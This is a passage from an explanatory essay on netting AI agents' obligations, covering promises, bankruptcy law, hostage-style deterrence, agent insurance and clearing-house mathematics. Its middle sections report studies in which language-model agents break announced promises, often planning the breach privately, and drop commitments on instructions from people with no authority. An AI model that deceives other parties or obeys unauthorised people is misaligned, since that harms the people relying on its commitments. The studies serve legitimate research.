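A damaged reputation can sometimes be repaired. If the maximum rating is 100, B needs nine perfect ratings to raise its average from 81 back to 90, since (810 + 900)/19 = 90. It has to earn them from new customers, and a bad rating for C doesn't reduce the number B needs.

A retraction works faster. If C revokes its rating under ERC-8004, the registry's standard summary leaves it out, and B's average returns to 90 at once. B and C could agree to revoke both ratings, but this would not be netting, because C's retraction repairs B's record whether or not B retracts anything. Neither retraction brings back customers who have already left.

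Courts can sometimes force a correction. Techdirt reports that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently because the system had confused them with other companies. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. The order could stop new readers from seeing the claims but not change the minds of people who had already read them.

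Harm to C's reputation can help B if it comes from evidence that C lied. Suppose a court finds that C made up its rating of the laboratory. Readers will then trust C less and have a reason to disregard what it wrote about B. B's false rating of C's work as an insurer gives them no such reason, and they may trust B less as well if they learn it is false.

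## Can promises about behaviour be set against each other?

In the four-agent example, the clinic (A) promised not to train any AI model on the laboratory's data, and the laboratory (B) promised not to pass the clinic's data to anyone else. Netting the two promises like opposite debts would leave the clinic free to train on the laboratory's data and the laboratory free to pass on the clinic's, which is what each party wanted to prevent.

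Suppose the data are confidential price lists, so that no patients are affected. If A trained on B's data, A would gain 20 and B would lose 50. If B passed on A's data, B would gain 30 and A would lose 60. The table shows the four possible results.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A 0, B 0 | A −60, B +30 |
| A breaks its promise | A +20, B −50 | A −40, B −20 |

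A is 20 better off if it trains on the data, and B is 30 better off if it passes the data on, whatever the other does. Without the promises, both would probably go ahead, leaving A at −40 and B at −20 instead of both at zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The promises are worth having because they can prevent that result, and netting them would bring it back.

### Mutual release

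A and B may still decide they no longer need the promises and release each other. This differs from netting because only the party that received a promise can give it up, while a debtor can often set off a debt without the creditor's consent. A could also release B and get nothing in return, and the promises need not be equal in value.

A release can hurt outsiders who relied on the promise. Suppose a manufacturer let A store its secret discounts alongside A's own prices because it knew that B had promised not to pass anything on. If A releases B, the manufacturer loses that protection without its consent. In English law, for example, a contract can give an outsider the right to enforce a promise. If the promisor knows that the outsider has relied on the promise, the parties generally can't cancel it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract allows them to. An outsider without such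 a right would need a separate agreement with A, or some other legal protection for its secrets.

Agents therefore need to know who each promise was made to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this with six models in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, an agent promises Alice that it will book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and somebody later cancels the request. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, someone she names or someone authorised by company policy can release the agent, so a higher rank alone is not enough.

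Each model went through 1,080 such episodes. Smaller models often failed to act on a valid release. Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled directly, typically because it acknowledged the cancellation and then lost track of it. Larger models obeyed people who had no authority to release them. When an ordinary colleague told them not to book the room, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone.

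Stating the rule in a paragraph of instructions largely fixed the larger models' error but not the smaller models'. Having the agent keep a ledger of its promises stopped the smaller models' kind of error in four of the five models tested with it. All these promises were between colleagues. If B's agent accepted a release from the wrong company, B would still owe A the promise, but its agent would act as if it didn't.

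### Which duties bankruptcy turns into money

Bankruptcy law has to sort promises in a similar way. Creditors with money claims usually get only part of what the debtor owes them, and the law can then discharge (cancel) the rest. The debtor must still perform any duty that isn't a claim.

Under section 101(5)(B) of the US Bankruptcy Code, the right to an equitable remedy for a breach counts as a claim only "if such breach gives rise to a right to payment". Equitable remedies are mostly court orders to do something or stop doing it.

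The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). A court ordered William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site, and he failed to do so. Ohio then had a receiver take control of the site and of Kovacs's assets. Kovacs could no longer do the work, and all Ohio wanted from him was money. The Court held that the cleanup order had become a debt, which bankruptcy could discharge. It left open whether bankruptcy could discharge the order not to cause further pollution.

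A federal appeals court later considered a promise not to do something, which is closer to the promises between A and B. Barry Udell had promised a carpet retailer not to run a similar business within 50 miles of Fort Wayne, Indiana, for three years after leaving his job. The contract entitled the retailer to a court order and $25,000 if he broke the promise. He soon bought a carpet store nearby and filed for bankruptcy days after a court ordered him to comply.

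Judge Skinner (1994), in *In the Matter of Barry Stuart Udell*, held that the retailer's right to the court order was not a claim. The $25,000 would compensate for harm already done, while the order would prevent future harm, so Udell couldn't escape the promise by paying. If the contract had let him choose between paying and staying away, the promise would have been a claim. Judge Flaum agreed with the result but thought the statute's wording supported the opposite result, because the same breach did give rise to a payment. He rejected the literal reading because it would let stalkers and polluters escape some court orders by filing for bankruptcy.

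Apex Oil was ordered to clean up oil that was contaminating groundwater in Hartford, Illinois, and sending fumes into houses. The oil came from a refinery that once belonged to Apex's corporate predecessor. Apex no longer had the staff or equipment to do the work, so it could comply only by paying another company, which it estimated would cost $150 million. In *United States of America v. Apex Oil Company, Inc*, Posner (2009) held that the duty had survived Apex's bankruptcy in the 1980s, because the environmental law behind the order gave the government no right to demand money instead. Nearly every court order costs the defendant something, so if cost were enough to create a claim, bankruptcy could discharge nearly all of them.

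Apex replied that a company facing such a bill would have to liquidate, leaving nobody to do the work. Posner accepted that this might sometimes happen but noted that the government apparently preferred the rule anyway. The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court's Denial of Certiorari in Apex Oil* reports that the Court declined to review the case in 2010.

Kovacs and Apex both had to clean up pollution and needed money to do it. Their cases came out differently because Ohio had started collecting money from Kovacs in place of the work. The outcome therefore depends on what the creditor can demand, regardless of how much performance would cost the debtor.

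Courts disagree about whether a promise not to compete is a claim in bankruptcy. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in 2001 that it isn't, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. But the court in *In re Ward* treated a franchisor's right to stop a former franchisee from competing as a claim. An Illinois bankruptcy court did the same in 2019, according to Lathrop GPM's *Bankruptcy Court Concludes That a Franchisor's Right to Injunctive Relief*.

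Suppose A goes bankrupt while it still holds B's data. If a court follows the Udell decision, A's promise not to train on the data survives, even if the contract also sets damages for any past training. If the contract instead lets A train on the data for a fee of 50, B has only a money claim, which might be netted against what B owes A. But even a promise that survives is of little use to B if A closes down and sells its computers, unless the promise also binds the buyer.

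### Promises as hostages

As with the patient files, opposite exposures may deter misuse even though they don't cancel, because each side holds something the other values. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Williamson (1983) compared such arrangements to an exchange of hostages and described them as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail. If he has nothing to confess, he can commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

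Raub also gives a simple condition for when a hostage works. Let R be what someone gets by honouring another's trust, T what they get by abusing it, and K what the hostage is worth to them. If they lose the hostage whenever they abuse the trust, they will behave honestly as long as

K > T − R.

In the example, T − R is 20 for A and 30 for B. Suppose each would discover a breach by the other and respond by breaking its own promise. A would then gain 20 by cheating but lose 60 when B retaliated, and B would gain 30 but lose 50, so neither has a reason to cheat first. The threats are also believable because retaliation is profitable. Once A has trained on B's data, B gains 30 by passing on A's.

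Netting the exposures would hide whether the promises are worth keeping. They are 60 and 50, a difference of 10. If the exposures were 15 and 5, the difference would still be 10, but the promises would no longer be worth keeping, because under a mutual release A would gain 20 and lose 15, and B would gain 30 and lose 5. To tell the two cases apart, A and B need to know both gross exposures and what each could gain by cheating.

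The deterrent can fail if the stakes are too unequal. Suppose B could gain 30 by passing on A's data, and A would lose 60 as a result. If A retaliated by training on B's data, A could recover only 20 and B would lose only 10.

It also fails if breaches are hard to detect. If A discovers B's breach with probability q, B's expected loss from retaliation is 50q, which exceeds its gain of 30 only if q is above 60%. For A, which has less to gain from a breach and more to lose from retaliation, the threshold is one in three. B's chance of detecting a breach by A may be lower than that, since A could train a model on its own computers without B noticing.

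Knowing when the last dealing will be can also undermine the deterrent. If both promises expire on 31 December, a party loses almost nothing by breaking its promise that day, because the other side's promise is about to end anyway. If both expect the promises to fail on the 31st, they have little to lose by breaking them on the 30th, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. A deposit handed over in advance avoids this problem. Raub notes that hostages can support cooperation even between parties who will deal with each other only once.

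Accidents are another weakness of setting promises against each other. Raub's fuller model includes things that go wrong without cheating, such as an employee leaving because of illness. Similarly, if B's agent leaked A's prices by mistake and A retaliated, both would lose.

Removing the exposures would also remove the deterrent. If A and B both deleted each other's data, neither could misuse it, but neither could threaten to misuse it if the other broke a different promise, such as a promise to do tests on time. It could be worse if only one side deleted the data. If B deleted A's price lists while A kept B's data, total exposure would fall from 110 to 50, but A could then gain 20 by training on B's data without fear of retaliation in kind.

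### Commitment devices

A commitment device enforces a promise, so the parties don't have to rely on retaliation. Chan and colleagues list escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts as existing examples. In an assurance contract, people pledge money to a project but pay only if enough others pledge too, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

Such devices can make promises support each other. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, future agents that run AI companies could each commit not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, so long as the others do the same. Each company could then hold back without falling behind its competitors. Netting these promises would release every company from its commitment and set off the race the promises were meant to prevent.

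Chan and colleagues doubt that language models respond reliably to the threats and social norms that enforce many human promises. In the short term, they put more hope in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can transfer money automatically when stated conditions are met. An agent can read the contract before relying on it.

However, a smart contract can act only on conditions it can check. It can easily check a payment on the same blockchain, but it can check the condition of a building only if a reliable source reports it in digital form. A could lock up a deposit of 25, more than the 20 it would gain by cheating, and agree that B gets the money if A trains on B's data, but the contract cannot check what A does on its own computers. Promises not to do something are especially hard to check, because keeping them produces no event for anyone to report.

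A user might also get round the device. Chan and colleagues point out that if it works by modifying the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how its model behaves, the user can shut the agent down. A clinic with such an agent could train on the data using other software. An effective device can also cause harm. An agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to a project the user doesn't want, and agents that can bind themselves to cooperate may do so in ways that harm outsiders, for example by fixing prices.

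### Do agents keep their promises to each other?

Experiments suggest that an announcement alone often doesn't bind a language model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games with three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, someone who announces 5 tokens but contributes none gains 2.5 compared with keeping the promise, and each of the others loses 2.5.

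On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could profit without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise.

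These rates probably overstate how often agents would break promises in business. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, prompted the models to maximise their payout, and ran each game for one round with no penalty for breaking a promise.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, chose their own public announcements and then acted. The results varied widely between games.

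| Model | Announcements broken in one game | In another game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |

Where breaches were most common, the agents had usually planned them in advance. But a breach didn't always do harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced they would order expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

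Repeated dealings sometimes made agents more reliable, as the hostage argument predicts. In the token game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke almost all their announcements in the first round but at most about 10% by the ninth. In the restaurant game, however, GPT-5.2 broke 90–100% of its announcements throughout. In a game where at least one player must volunteer to bear a cost, the share it broke rose from 10% to over 30%.

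Mixing models also led to unequal earnings, because some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If A's and B's agents run on different models, identically worded promises may therefore protect the two companies unequally.

Agents also break promises they have no reason to break. When nobody cancelled the request and the company had no stated policy, the six models that Wei and colleagues tested broke between 8% and 64% of their promises. Some of these failures were reasonable, because one of the six types of task left out the text the agent was supposed to post, and some models asked for it instead of posting. This could account for all of gpt-6.1-sol's 17% failure rate. The threat of retaliation won't deter an agent that has forgotten its promise, but it may give the agent's principal a reason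 to choose a more reliable agent.

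## Can these exposures be turned into money first?

The clinic (A) and the laboratory (B) could set a price for breaking each of their promises. If their contract made A pay 50 for training on B's data and B pay 60 for passing on A's, any breach would create an ordinary debt, and if both breached, they could net the two debts. Other exposures could be priced too. The deleted ledger and the wrong order each cost 60, and courts set compensation for leaked records and damaged reputations.

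If this works in general, the exposures described so far can be netted once somebody prices them. The objection is serious because people who refuse to price such things usually price them implicitly anyway. A clinic that turns down a data security improvement that costs 10,000 a year has decided that the extra protection is worth less than that. An explicit price would at least let its patients see that decision and dispute it.

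### Replacing what never arrived

Financial markets already turn duties to deliver things into money. Banks write most of their private derivatives contracts under the ISDA Master Agreement, a standard form from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. According to ISDA, when the contracts end early, the agreement's close-out netting combines their estimated values with any sums due but unpaid.

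A signed copy of the 2002 version, published by the US bank regulator FDIC, shows how the valuation works. An asset that should already have arrived, such as a bond, counts at its fair market value on the day it was due. For a contract that still had time to run, the party that did not default estimates what it would cost to replace the contract, using price quotes, market data or its own models. This estimate is the close-out amount, which is negative if replacing the contract would bring a gain. The defaulting party then owes

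close-out amounts + unpaid sums due to the other party − unpaid sums due to the defaulting party.

Suppose a defaulting party failed to deliver bonds worth 40 to a bank, and the bank owes it 25 in cash. They also have two unfinished contracts. Replacing one would cost the bank 15, and replacing the other would bring in 10. The defaulting party owes the bank 40 − 25 + 15 − 10 = 20. If the result were negative, the bank would have to pay. If the amount of a separate debt is still unsettled, the agreement lets the bank deduct a good-faith estimate and correct it later.

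Clearing houses also pay money when goods fail to arrive. Under CME Group's *Delivery Facilities and Procedures*, the rules of a large Chicago exchange, the clearing house owes the innocent member "financial performance", which covers the reasonable cost of replacing the goods, plus related fines and fees, but never the goods themselves. For agricultural products such as cattle, the payment can't exceed the gap between the contract price and the market price. A meat packer that agreed to pay 100 for cattle that now cost 112 gets at most 12, has to find other cattle, and bears the loss if its plant stands idle in the meantime.

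Both methods work because the bank can buy another bond and the packer can buy more cattle, and the price of the replacement measures the loss. This is partly true of the supplier's ledger, which the supplier can reconstruct for 60. But nobody sells a replacement for a secret that has become public, so there is no replacement price to measure that loss.

The law of damages even compensates for things nobody can replace. In an example from UNIDROIT's *Chapter 7*, a courier ruins a rare manuscript on its way to an exhibition and owes the national library €100,000 for the manuscript's loss in value. The payment covers the library's financial loss but does not restore the manuscript.

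### Agreeing on a price in advance

Parties can also set a price themselves before anything goes wrong, but a court may treat the agreed sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Under the current English test, set by the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a clause fails if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance.

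In one of the cases, a driver overstayed the two-hour limit at a retail park by almost an hour, and the parking operator demanded £85. The charge exceeded any loss to the operator, but the Court upheld it because the operator and the landowners had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers and paying for the scheme.

The other case concerned promises much like those between A and B. Talal El Makdessi sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and the buyer could make him sell his remaining shares cheaply. He broke it, and the Court upheld both terms. It treated them as part of the price of the business, so the penalty rule did not apply. The Court accepted that it could not value El Makdessi's loyalty and left that to the parties, who knew the business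 best.

This helps the case for pricing because it lets two companies agree on a value that no court could calculate. The UNIDROIT Principles are at least as generous. They entitle the injured party to the agreed sum whatever its actual loss, though a court may reduce a grossly excessive sum. In UNIDROIT's example, a club dismisses its football coach without cause, and he collects the agreed A$200,000 even though another team immediately hires him at double the salary.

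An agreed sum also discourages breaches. In the earlier example, A would gain 20 by training on B's data and B would gain 30 by passing on A's. If A must pay 50 for a breach and B must pay 60, neither can expect to gain by cheating if A thinks its chance of being caught is above 40% and B thinks its own is above 50%.

Now suppose both cheat anyway. As before, this leaves A at −40 and B at −20. B owes A 60 and A owes B 50, so B pays A 10 and both end at −30. Netting cuts the payments from 110 to 10, but the combined loss is still 60.

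The parties could also try to net the two prices before anyone has broken a promise. B would pay A 10 at the start, and both would be free of their promises. Both would then misuse the data and end at −30 each, as they would if they netted the promises themselves. The prices are useful mainly because they deter misuse, and netting them early removes that deterrent.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

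*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this kind of pricing to AI agents. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding payments, posting collateral and compensating users when an agent fails. The standard divides jobs into two types.

In a fee-only job, such as making a slide deck, the user risks only the fee. The fee sits in escrow until someone checks the work, and the user gets a refund if it is defective. In a fund-involving job, such as trading, the agent needs control of the user's money before anyone can check the result, so holding the fee in escrow does not protect that money.

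In the paper's main example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's software assistant and the agent sign an agreement that sets the task, a $2 fee, the deadline and the test for success.
2. The assistant puts the fee in escrow.
3. The agent asks for the $10. An underwriter, which takes on risk for a price, quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral from the agent.
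4. Andy pays the premium and the agent posts the collateral. If either refuses, the job can continue only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk.
5. The agent receives the $10, changes it and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The agent may forfeit its collateral.

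The two types do not cover all losses, even financial ones. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job in which the user can lose only the fee. But they warn that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits and lawsuits, and a refund of the fee would not pay for those.

To test the design, the researchers simulated an underwriter. Let M be the money at stake and p the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The agent must post a share σ of M as collateral, where

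σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m))).

Here m is the risk at which the agent must post half of M, and s sets how steeply the requirement rises around that point. The underwriter stands to lose only what the collateral doesn't cover, so it charges a premium of

p × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ),

where λ is its margin for costs and profit. With M = 1,000, no margin, and one of the settings the researchers tried (m = 0.2 and s = 10), the terms are:

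| Estimated chance of failure | Agent's collateral | User's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 269 | 73 |
| 30% | 731 | 81 |
| 50% | 953 | 24 |

The riskiest job has the lowest premium because the agent's own collateral would cover almost the whole loss. Many agents would refuse to post that much. In the simulation, an agent's willingness to post fell from 90% when the collateral was negligible to 10% when it equalled the full amount.

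Each simulated run contained 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew the true risks and added no margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without underwriting. With a margin of 100%, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower than without underwriting. Requiring collateral also stopped some of the riskiest jobs from going ahead, which cut the failure rate by 12–23%.

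These reductions look better than they are, because the measure of users' losses leaves out premiums. If the underwriter adds no margin, premiums equal its payouts on average. Users as a group then gain only from forfeited collateral and avoided failures, though an individual user may still prefer a small, certain cost to a large, unlikely loss.

The underwriter finished 1,412 behind with no margin and 3,419 ahead with a margin of 10%. Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a margin to survive. That is sensible advice, but by their own formulas the underwriter should break even on average without one, so this deficit was bad luck.

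Errors in judging risk did far more damage. An underwriter that missed every real danger and raised no false alarms lost 67,483, while its users did very well because it gave cover away. The researchers did not try to match real failure rates, so the results show how the parts interact but can't be used to predict what cover would cost.

### Extending the standard beyond money

In a footnote, Hua and colleagues call it "straightforward" to extend their model to non-monetary assets, though "highly context-dependent and personalized". We can try this with the records that A and B exchanged. Suppose each leaked record would cost €100, so a leak of all 1,000 would cost €100,000, and the chance of such a leak is 1% a year. With the same settings as in the table, the laboratory would post about €13,000 in collateral and the clinic would pay a premium of about €870.

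The calculation is simple, but both results quadruple if the right figure is €400 per record, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two figures. An average also hides how much more a leak would hurt some patients than others.

Settlement is harder still. Changing money produces a bank receipt, but a leak may leave no trace that the clinic can find, or may come to light years after the deadline for claims. Another problem is that the standard provides for paying the user who ordered the job, here the clinic, rather than the patients whose secrets were leaked.

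Later in the paper, Hua and colleagues largely concede the point. They list privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm among the failures with no agreed monetary measure, and they call for research into substitutes that a contract could specify and an auditor could check. Most of the problem remains after the formula is written down.

### What courts pay for lost data

European courts have begun to put monetary values on harm to privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation even if they have lost no money. In one of the main cases, the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. It linked one man to a particular party, which left him feeling upset and exposed. He claimed €1,000, although the company hadn't passed the information on to anyone.

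In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to money. The claimant must show damage that the breach caused, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The Court left each member state to decide how to calculate the amount, so there is no common European price for such damage.

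In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of one's data is itself damage. Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the victim doesn't have to show any further consequences. Unknown outsiders had collected Facebook users' data by guessing phone numbers, and data from more than 500 million users appeared on the internet in April 2021, according to DLA Piper. The claimant had asked for €1,000, but the court considered about €100 appropriate and sent the case back for another hearing, as Insurance Journal's *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation* (2024) reports. The consumer federation vzbv has brought a collective action for other victims.

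In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-354/22* (2025) ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a visitor to an EU website. He had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on the Commission's login page, which sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States. According to Goodwin Procter's *EU Court Orders Damages for the Unlawful Transfer of Personal Data*, this was the first time an EU court had awarded damages for breaking the rules on international data transfers.

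| Case | What happened to the data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users, 2024 | Strangers collected users' data and published it | About €100 suggested |
| EU website visitor, 2025 | The Commission's site sent one IP address to Meta | €400 awarded |

The larger amount went to the person whose data had apparently travelled less far. The cases are not fully comparable because, as Taylor Wessing points out, the second fell mainly under a separate regulation for EU institutions. But someone using these two cases to price the 1,000 records could reach €100,000 or €400,000.

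The prices also come late. The outsiders collected the Facebook data in 2018 and 2019, and the German court suggested its figure at the end of 2024. A hub that settled accounts every month would have had no figure to use for about five years. The court also priced a leak that had actually happened. Taylor Wessing expects that a company would owe nothing if it merely stored data on an unsecured server and could rule out that anyone had downloaded it. The people in the files would still have been exposed, but that exposure may never become a claim.

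These awards also don't serve the purpose of an agreed penalty. According to Heuking (2024), the German court stressed that GDPR damages serve only to compensate, so several infringements don't raise the amount. A company that could earn €150 from misusing a record would still profit after paying €100 in damages, unless a regulator also fined it.

Reputation is no easier to price. In UNIDROIT's example, a young architect wins a widely reported museum commission and then loses it to someone more experienced. He can claim for the harm to his reputation and for the lost chance to become better known. If nobody can establish the amount, the court sets it at its discretion. It may also order a newspaper notice, which can reach readers whose opinion of him would not change if he were paid.

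### What insurers will cover

Insurance could put a price on these exposures before anything goes wrong. A company needs one kind of cover for damage that an agent does to the company's own systems, data or reputation, and another for claims by customers and outsiders. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most cover for agents is still "silent", meaning that it comes from general policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, whose prices don't account for the risk from agents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers. They therefore have an interest in a larger market, though their account of the present one is unflattering to insurers.

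Silent cover sets no price on an agent's mistakes, and the policyholder may learn only after a loss whether the policy applies. Insurers have started to add exclusions, which make coverage clearer but leave companies to bear the risk themselves. Some policies now explicitly cover AI agents, but their terms are inconsistent.

Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to rely more on tests of each system's performance. They also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses in many of them at once.

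Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing 100 because of an agent. Their insurer can expect claims of 1,000 a year, and a premium of 1 per company would cover them on average. If the failures are independent, total claims will almost never exceed 2,000. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, there will usually be no claims, but in one year out of a hundred claims will total 100,000. The fair premium is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

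For this reason, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, at least for now. They think policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. Until then, some of the largest exposures will have no price because nobody will sell cover for them.

### Lessons from environmental offsets

Lawmakers have tried for decades to offset environmental harms with unlike benefits. A developer who drains a wetland can often pay someone to restore another, and a company that emits carbon dioxide can buy credits from a project that reduces emissions elsewhere. In both cases, the harm and the benefit can cancel because they are measured in a common unit, such as acres or tonnes.

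James Salzman and J. B. Ruhl argued in *Currencies and the Commodification of Environmental Law* (2000) that such units can hide differences of type, place and time. Suppose a developer drains ten acres of marsh beside a town and pays for ten acres of ponds 50 miles away, which will take five years to mature. The account balances in acres, but the marsh's birds may not live on ponds, the town has lost its protection against floods, and for five years there is less wetland than before.

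Agents' exposures differ in the same ways. A leaked file and a false rating are different types of harm, and they fall on different people, just as the marsh and the ponds serve different towns. A leak today may also come years before the other side breaks its promise, if it ever does. Pricing the exposures in euros would hide these differences at least as much as measuring the marsh and the ponds in acres does.

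Carbon dioxide ought to be the easiest case, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air. But offsets have cut emissions by much less than claimed. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of 2,346 projects that had received credits for almost a billion tonnes. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, but only 25% for projects that prevent deforestation and 11% for those that provide cleaner cooking stoves.

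At the average rate, a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 credits has offset fewer than 16 tonnes, while its accounts show net emissions of zero. The tonne is a sound unit, but measuring a project's benefit requires knowing how much its area would have emitted without it. Buyers and sellers have little reason to check, since a generous count gives sellers more credits to sell and buyers lower prices. The same could happen if an agent's owner earned credit for leaks that the agent's safeguards had supposedly prevented, because the people whose data was at risk would have no part in the deal.

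### Who gets paid when the awards are netted

Part of an exposure becomes a money claim once a court, a contract or an insurer has fixed an amount. That claim can safely be netted against an opposite one if the party that holds the first also owes the second, as with the claims for the ledger and the wrong order.

Awards for leaked data are different, because they belong to patients. Suppose A's agent leaks the files of B's 1,000 patients, and B's agent leaks the files of A's 1,000 patients. Each patient wins €100 from the organisation they had trusted with their file, so A and B each owe their own patients €100,000. Suppose their contract lets each recover that sum from the other, whose agent caused the leak. These claims are between the same parties, in the same currency and for the same amount, so A and B can net them to zero. If both are solvent, all the patients get their money.

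Now suppose B is bankrupt, with no other assets or creditors. Without netting, A would have to pay €100,000 into B's estate. A has a claim of €100,000 on the estate, and the claims of B's patients also total €100,000, so A would get back €50,000 and the patients would share the other €50,000, or €50 each. With netting, A pays nothing, so the estate is empty and B's patients receive nothing from it. A keeps the €50,000 they would have shared, unless they can also sue A for the leak.

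## How much exposure is left when only the money is netted?

In the four-agent example, a hub cuts the month's payments from 320 to 50. It leaves everything else as it was.

| What the four agents ran up | Before netting | After netting |
|---|---|---|
| Money debts | 320 | 50 |
| Patients whose records a second organisation now holds | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Companies that lost 60 through another company's agent | 2 | 2 |
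| Average ratings pushed from 90 down to 81 | 2 | 2 |
| Possible losses from broken promises, at the price-list figures | 110 | 110 |

The hub removes 84% of the exposure in the first row, but only 63% (from 430 to 160) when the promises, which already have a price, are included. The 63% figure still excludes the patients and the ratings.

The net sum can also stay the same while exposure grows. Suppose that next month the clinic (A) and the laboratory (B) each do extra work worth 50 for the other, and each sends the other the records of 500 more patients. The extra debts cancel, so the hub still moves 50. But the number of patients whose records are held by a second organisation rises from 2,000 to 3,000.

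### When clearing one class raises the total

Clearing only part of what two parties owe each other can increase their exposure, as it did for the two banks that moved their swaps but not their credit derivatives to a central counterparty (CCP). Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the loss of bilateral netting outweighs the gain from multilateral netting.

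In the model, N parties all deal with one another in K classes of contract. For each pair and each class, the value of the contracts if somebody defaults is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A party is exposed only when the value to it is positive, so its expected exposure to one counterparty in one class is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Without a CCP, each party nets all K classes with each counterparty. Gains in some classes partly offset losses in others, so the total has a standard deviation of σ√K, less than the σK it would have if all the classes moved together. With N − 1 counterparties, a party's expected exposure is

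(N − 1)σ√(K/2π).

If a CCP clears one class, each pair can net only the other K − 1. In return, each party can net the cleared class across all its counterparties. Its expected exposure becomes

(N − 1)σ√((K − 1)/2π) + σ√((N − 1)/2π).

The second expression is smaller if √(N − 1) < (N − 1)(√K − √(K − 1)), which simplifies to

K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

With two classes, clearing one helps only if there are at least seven parties, because six give 36/20, or 1.8, which is less than two, while seven give 49/24, or about 2.04. With five classes, clearing one helps only if there are at least 19 parties, because 18 give 4.76 and 19 give 5.01.

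These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. With the Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more likely, *Network Structure and Counterparty Credit Risk* (von Felbert, 2015) finds that 6 parties are enough for clearing to reduce expected exposure with two classes, and 18 with five. The pattern of trading matters more. In its example of a two-tier market with six parties and two classes, clearing raises total expected exposure from 7.5 to 8.875, but would have reduced it if every pair had traded.

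The average also doesn't show how much exposures vary. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* finds cases in which a CCP raises the expected exposure but reduces its variance, which some firms might accept.

### The replies

Cont and Kokholm (2012), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, object that real classes of derivatives differ in risk and are correlated. Credit derivatives made up about 7% of the private derivatives market by gross market value in 2010. If they carry the same risk per dollar as other derivatives, a CCP that clears only credit derivatives needs an unrealistic 461 members before it reduces expected exposure. If credit derivatives are three times as risky, it needs 54 members. If the classes also have a correlation of 10%, it needs only 17.

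Multilateral netting has more exposure to remove when a class is riskier. Classes that tend to move together offset each other less between two parties, so splitting them up loses less netting.

Cont and Kokholm also estimated the effect for 20 large dealers, using the positions of ten US banks and assuming ten identical European ones. The table gives total expected exposure as a share of its level without clearing.

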